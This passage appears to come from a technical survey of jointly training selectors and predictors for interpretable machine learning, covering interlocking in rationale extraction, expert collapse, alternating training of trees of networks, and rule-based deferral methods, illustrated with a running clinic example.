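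| Test | Older design: accuracy | Older design: picks first sentence | A2R: accuracy | A2R: picks first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma, 10 passes | 82.6% | 14.5% | 84.5% | 10.4% |
| Aroma, 20 passes | 76.8% | 80.5% | 80.0% | 41.5% |
| Palate, 10 passes | 77.3% | 63.9% | 82.8% | 27.5% |
| Palate, 20 passes | 75.6% | 100.0% | 76.7% | 97.0% |
| Aroma, 80% clue | 83.3% | 99.9% | 85.8% | 29.8% |
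| Palate, 80% clue | 82.0% | 100.0% | 83.6% | 29.6% |

The first sentence contained the right passage in at most 0.5% of the test reviews, so nearly all of these picks were wrong. They barely lowered accuracy, though. In the last row, the older design picked the wrong sentence every time, yet its accuracy was only 1.6 points lower than A2R's. A clinic that checked only the error rate could easily fail to notice that its tree selects the wrong tests.

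A2R also failed after 20 passes on palate. In theory, a version guided only by the second predictor shouldn't interlock, but it picked the first sentence 97.3% of the time. Yu and colleagues suspect that the predictor's gradients had almost vanished, so this case may combine interlocking with the gradient problems of the previous section.

The effect was smaller without deliberate traps. F1 measures the overlap between the selected words and those that people had marked, with 100 for a perfect match. For palate, A2R scored 58.0 and the older design 51.0. For aroma, they scored 70.0 and 65.9, and for appearance they were nearly equal.

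### Later attempts to escape

*Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) objects that A2R can't guarantee an escape from interlocking and that it adds a setting the builder has to tune. The tuning seems a minor problem, since Yu and colleagues got reasonable results with values from 0.1 to 2. The missing guarantee matters more, as the palate test shows.

Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, train a new predictor from scratch for every selector they consider, so no predictor can be biased towards an earlier selector. They start with a group of random selectors, hold each one fixed while its predictor learns from its selections, and then score the pair. They make new selectors by mixing and slightly altering the best ones, and repeat the process.

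On social media posts labelled for hate speech, the new method had an overlap score of 42.6, compared with 36.2 for the best of four rivals, but its classification score was lower, at 69.7 against 73.9. When training began with a selector that had learned to signal the label through the first word, the rivals' overlap scores ranged from 7.2 to 34.3, while the new method reached 42.8 with a longer search. That test was easier for the new method, because only one selector in its starting group had this flaw and the search could discard it. The new method took about 78 minutes per run, compared with 4 for the rivals, even though no post was longer than 30 words or word pieces.

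The method also learned to select nothing from posts without hate speech. Ruggeri and Signorelli see this as useful flexibility, but it is label encoding, because the predictor can infer the label from the empty selection alone. Training a predictor from scratch prevents interlocking, but the new predictor can still learn to use labels encoded in the selections.

Using a more powerful network doesn't solve the problem either. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* that replacing a small recurrent network with BERT lowered the overlap score of the older design from 44.9 to 32.0 and that of a newer method from 56.5 to 38.4. They attribute the drop mainly to BERT's internal representations, which are so similar for different words that the selector struggles to distinguish them. A powerful predictor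 then worsens the problem by fitting the wrong selections well.

Features that merely accompany the right answer, such as praise for taste in a review rated for appearance, can create extra traps for the selector. *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains the selector to find the text whose removal changes the prediction most. Removing the praise for taste should change the prediction little if the comments on appearance are still there.

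All of these experiments used neural selectors on text. A short tree has fewer possible choices, so it is more practical to train fresh predictors. If the splits are fixed and the clinic assigns one of two panels to each of three leaves, there are only eight possible assignments, and the clinic could train a network for each. With eight leaves and 12 panels, there would be about 430 million.

A solution that takes less compute is to train one predictor on random panels before fitting the tree, as REAL-X does with randomly hidden features. The network has then already been trained on X-rays when the tree first selects one. However, because one network has to handle many panels, it may predict less accurately from each one than a network trained only on that panel.

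### When one network gets all the cases

Routing has a similar problem called expert collapse, in which one network gets most of the cases and the others never learn. Suppose the clinic starts with two untrained networks, and by chance network A is wrong on 45% of patients and network B on 48%. The selector therefore sends everyone to A. After training, A is wrong on 10%, while B, which has received no patients, is still wrong on 48%. Sending the older patients to B would now seem to increase errors, even if B could learn to diagnose them with a 5% error rate.

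With a soft gate, collapse is more gradual. The slopes for B's weights shrink with its share of the blend, so a network with a share of 0.01 gets only tiny corrections. Collapse can also happen in a tree, as in the CT-scan experiment by Panda and colleagues, where the straight-through estimator used far fewer leaves than the gradual blend.

After collapse, two of the networks in a three-network tree may be almost untrained, but someone reading the finished tree could mistake all three for specialists. An auditor can check for this by counting the training cases at each leaf and running every network on the other leaves' cases.

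A builder could penalize uneven shares of cases during training, but equal shares aren't always right. In the clinic, 60 of every 100 patients belong in the no-fever leaf. It may be better to start every leaf with a copy of a network already trained on all the cases, so that no leaf begins at a disadvantage.

### Taking turns

Another way to train the parts together is to update one while the others stay fixed. Jordan and Jacobs did this for their tree-shaped mixtures in 1994, using expectation-maximization. The first half of each round calculates how much responsibility each expert has for a case:

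$$r_j = \frac{g_j(x)\, p_j(y \mid x)}{\sum_k g_k(x)\, p_k(y \mid x)}.$$

As before, $g_j$ is an expert's weight and $p_j$ is the probability it gave to the true answer. For the 72-year-old in the routing example, the three experts have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and gave pneumonia probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. If this patient has pneumonia, the experts' responsibilities are 86%, 11% and 3%. If not, they are 26%, 44% and 30%, because the first expert gave the true answer a probability of only 0.1.

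The second half of the round refits each expert, weighting each case by the expert's responsibility for it, and refits each gate to predict how responsibility divides among its branches. As long as the refits are improvements, a full round never lowers the probability that the mixture gives to the training labels. But training can still stop at a poor solution, and collapse remains possible because an expert with almost no responsibility gets almost no data. The gates are also soft, so a builder who wants a readable tree still has to harden them.

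Zharmagambetov and Carreira-Perpiñán (2021), in *Learning a Tree of Neural Nets*, take turns with hard splits. Their tree has a fixed depth and begins with random splits, with a copy of the same pretrained network at every leaf. Each round has two kinds of step:

1. Each leaf's network trains by gradient descent on the cases that currently reach it.
2. At each split, the program checks which branch would give the better answer for each case, with everything below the split held fixed. It then fits a simple classifier that sends cases to the better branch.

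The program works up from the leaves and usually repeats this pass for 20 rounds. It doesn't need a gradient for the splits because it compares the actual results of going left and right. The penalized error can't rise from round to round if the program keeps an old split or network whenever the new one is worse.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using standard image networks called ResNets:

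| System | Error | Stored weights | Operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 20-layer network | 8.51% | 0.27 million | 58 million |
| Tree with four 20-layer networks | 7.81% | 1.07 million | 58 million |
| One 56-layer network | 6.73% | 0.85 million | 183 million |
| Tree with two 56-layer networks | 6.51% | 1.70 million | 183 million |
| One 110-layer network | 6.43% | 1.70 million | 370 million |

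A tree of networks takes about as long to run as one of its networks, because each image goes to only one leaf. Zharmagambetov and Carreira-Perpiñán conclude that a tree of small networks is better than a deeper network. The table supports this for speed but not for accuracy. The 110-layer network had a slightly lower error than the tree with the same number of weights, and the 56-layer network had a lower error than the tree of four 20-layer networks, even though it had fewer weights.

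The branches of the examined tree didn't collapse. Its four leaves received between 10,560 and 15,987 of the 50,000 training images, and the first split separated most animals from man-made objects. A reader can therefore see which classes each network handles. Following a single image through the tree is much harder because each split tests a weighted sum of raw pixels. For a table of patient data, a builder could instead fit the best single-feature test at each split, since the method only needs some way to separate cases that should go left from cases that should go right.

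### Network first or rules first

Training the selector and network one after the other can avoid much of this back-and-forth. Ferry and colleagues compared the two possible orders using HybridCORELS, their program for finding optimal rule lists.

If the network is trained first, the rules can correct its mistakes, as in Wang's method. But the network has then learned to handle every case, including those the rules later take over.

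If the rules come first, the network can specialize in what is left. The difficulty is that the program has to choose the rules without knowing how well the network will do. HybridCORELS assumes that the network will make no avoidable mistakes. For a rule list that makes $E_r$ errors on the cases it covers, it minimizes

$$\frac{E_r + \text{unavoidable errors on the other cases}}{N},$$

plus the same small penalties as before. Errors are "unavoidable" only where identical inputs have different labels.

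This assumption can overestimate the network. Suppose half of 20 patients are ill, but their records contain no hint of which ones. Any model would get about 10 wrong on 20 new patients like these. But if no two records are identical, the program assumes the network will get all 20 right, so it may defer them to the network instead of patients the network could help. The rough estimate is still useful, because a version that ignored the task left to the network did worse at medium and high coverage.

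Once the rules are fixed, the network trains on all the cases, but a mistake on a deferred case counts $e^\alpha$ times as much as a mistake on a covered one (2.7 times when $\alpha$ is 1, 7.4 times when it is 2). In tests with AdaBoost as the black box, setting $\alpha$ to 2 improved accuracy on new deferred cases in 93% of experiments. The largest gain at any setting was 2.27 points, on the Texas employment data with at least 95% coverage. Very high values of $\alpha$ sometimes reduced accuracy on the census income data because the black box overfitted the few deferred cases.

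Neither training order was better in every case. On the Texas data, the four-rule system described earlier was trained network-first and was right 73.7% of the time at 73.0% coverage. A rules-first system with six rules was right 74.0% of the time at 70.1% coverage. Rules-first did worse on that dataset above about 85% coverage, but it produced most of the hybrids that beat the black box alone on the reoffending data. The differences are small, so a builder who already has a good network has little reason to start again with the rules.

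### Deferring to a network that has memorized

Heile and colleagues warn of another risk in training the black box first. The tree may defer mostly on cases whose training labels the black box has memorized, and the black box may then do badly on new cases of the same kind.

Training the next black box on the deferred cases alone could make this worse, because a small set of cases is easier to memorize. Heile and colleagues therefore keep all the cases but give less weight to those far from the deferred region. After each tree, case $i$ gets the weight

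$$w_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the trees so far defer it} \\ (1-\mu)(1 + d_i)^{-\gamma} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $d_i$ is the smallest change that would make the trees defer the case. The program measures it in ranks, so the units of the features don't matter. If the clinic defers everyone over 60, and 4% of patients are between 57 and 60, a 57-year-old without fever has a distance of about 0.04. The setting $\mu$ lowers the weight of all cases the trees answer, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.

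With $\mu = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 2$, the 57-year-old gets a weight of 0.46, and a patient at a distance of 0.4 gets 0.26. So the black box can still learn from patients just below the threshold, who probably resemble those just above it. If $\gamma$ is zero, distance doesn't matter and the formula works like the weighting in HybridCORELS.

The evidence that reweighting improves accuracy is weak. Heile and colleagues compared the final, reweighted black box with an ordinary XGBoost model on the deferred test cases. They could not distinguish the two models' accuracy on the ten datasets in their main comparison, but the reweighted model was simpler, needing up to 46% fewer splits per deferred case. The comparison doesn't show how much worse a black box trained only on the deferred cases would have been.

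### Copying a selector into a tree

Distilling a trained selector into a tree gives the tree a fixed label for each case, so the predictor can stay the same while the tree learns. But the finished tree makes some choices that the original selector wouldn't have, and the predictor may not have been trained to handle them.

Suppose the clinic's original selector orders X-rays for 40 of every 100 patients, and 30 of those 40 have pneumonia. The network learns that 75% of patients with an X-ray are ill, and uses this rate when an image is unclear. The simpler tree orders X-rays for 60 of every 100 patients, of whom 33, or 55%, are ill. The network will now diagnose pneumonia too often, even though it reads the images as well as before. Some patients may also have a combination of tests that the network has never received as input.

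The predictor should therefore train again on the panels that the tree chooses, which is the last step in TREACT. This step adapts the network to that tree, so another tree tested with the same network could look worse for the same reason as in interlocking. It is fairer to compare trees before this step, using a predictor that has learned to handle many panels, or to retrain the predictor separately for each tree.

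The tree also needs suitable training cases. If it learns only from situations that the original selector reached, it may choose poorly after making a different choice. DAgger, which Huang and colleagues give as one way to collect training cases for TAFA's trees, addresses this by running the tree, recording the situations that arise, and labeling them with what the original selector would have done.

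With similar numbers of leaves, TAFA's distilled trees consistently scored better than trees that two other methods, DDT and SYMPOL, trained directly by reinforcement learning. DDT trains a soft tree and hardens it at the end, while SYMPOL, which Marton helped to develop, trains a hard tree from the start. All three methods used the same classifier and the same penalty for using features.

The result shows that a copied tree can beat a directly trained one of similar size. Distillation probably isn't the only reason, since TAFA's feature sets and separate trees for each step also helped. None of the three methods changed the classifier while training the tree, so the comparison doesn't test joint training of a tree and a network.

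### Is joint training necessary?

In principle, joint training can find any solution that staged training can, and more. The advantage is easiest to see in routing. Suppose the clinic has one general network that is wrong on 8% of patients in every age group. Splitting on age wouldn't help a tree predict that network's errors. But two specialists, one for older and one for younger patients, might each be wrong on only 4%. Staged training can't find this split from the general network's errors, because the specialists don't exist yet. A method that alternates between moving the split and retraining the networks could find it.

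Ferry and colleagues agree that training both parts at once could in theory give the best results, but they leave it as an open problem. Even if joint training has a better optimum, it may not reach it. In the two-sentence example, joint training ends with the worse sentence, while a predictor that first learned both sentences well would lead the selector to the better one.

Staged methods have done well at two of the selector's three jobs. For deferral, HybridCORELS reached about 70% coverage on two datasets without losing accuracy. For choosing features, TREACT's trees came within 0.001 of their neural teacher's AUROC in the pointer simulation. Joint training has little room to improve on these results, although TREACT's trees fell further short of their teacher on the alcohol diaries. Distilling a selector that was trained together with the predictor also keeps some of the benefit of joint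 training.

Training the selector and networks together is easier to justify for routing, where the networks need to specialize. Even there, the trees of ResNets lowered the error by only 0.2 to 0.7 points compared with one network of the same depth. Zharmagambetov and Carreira-Perpiñán didn't compare them with a tree that was fixed before its networks specialized, so some of that gain might be possible without alternating between updates to the tree and the networks. A builder could test this by fitting the splits once, training the leaf networks, and checking whether further rounds reduce the error on new cases.
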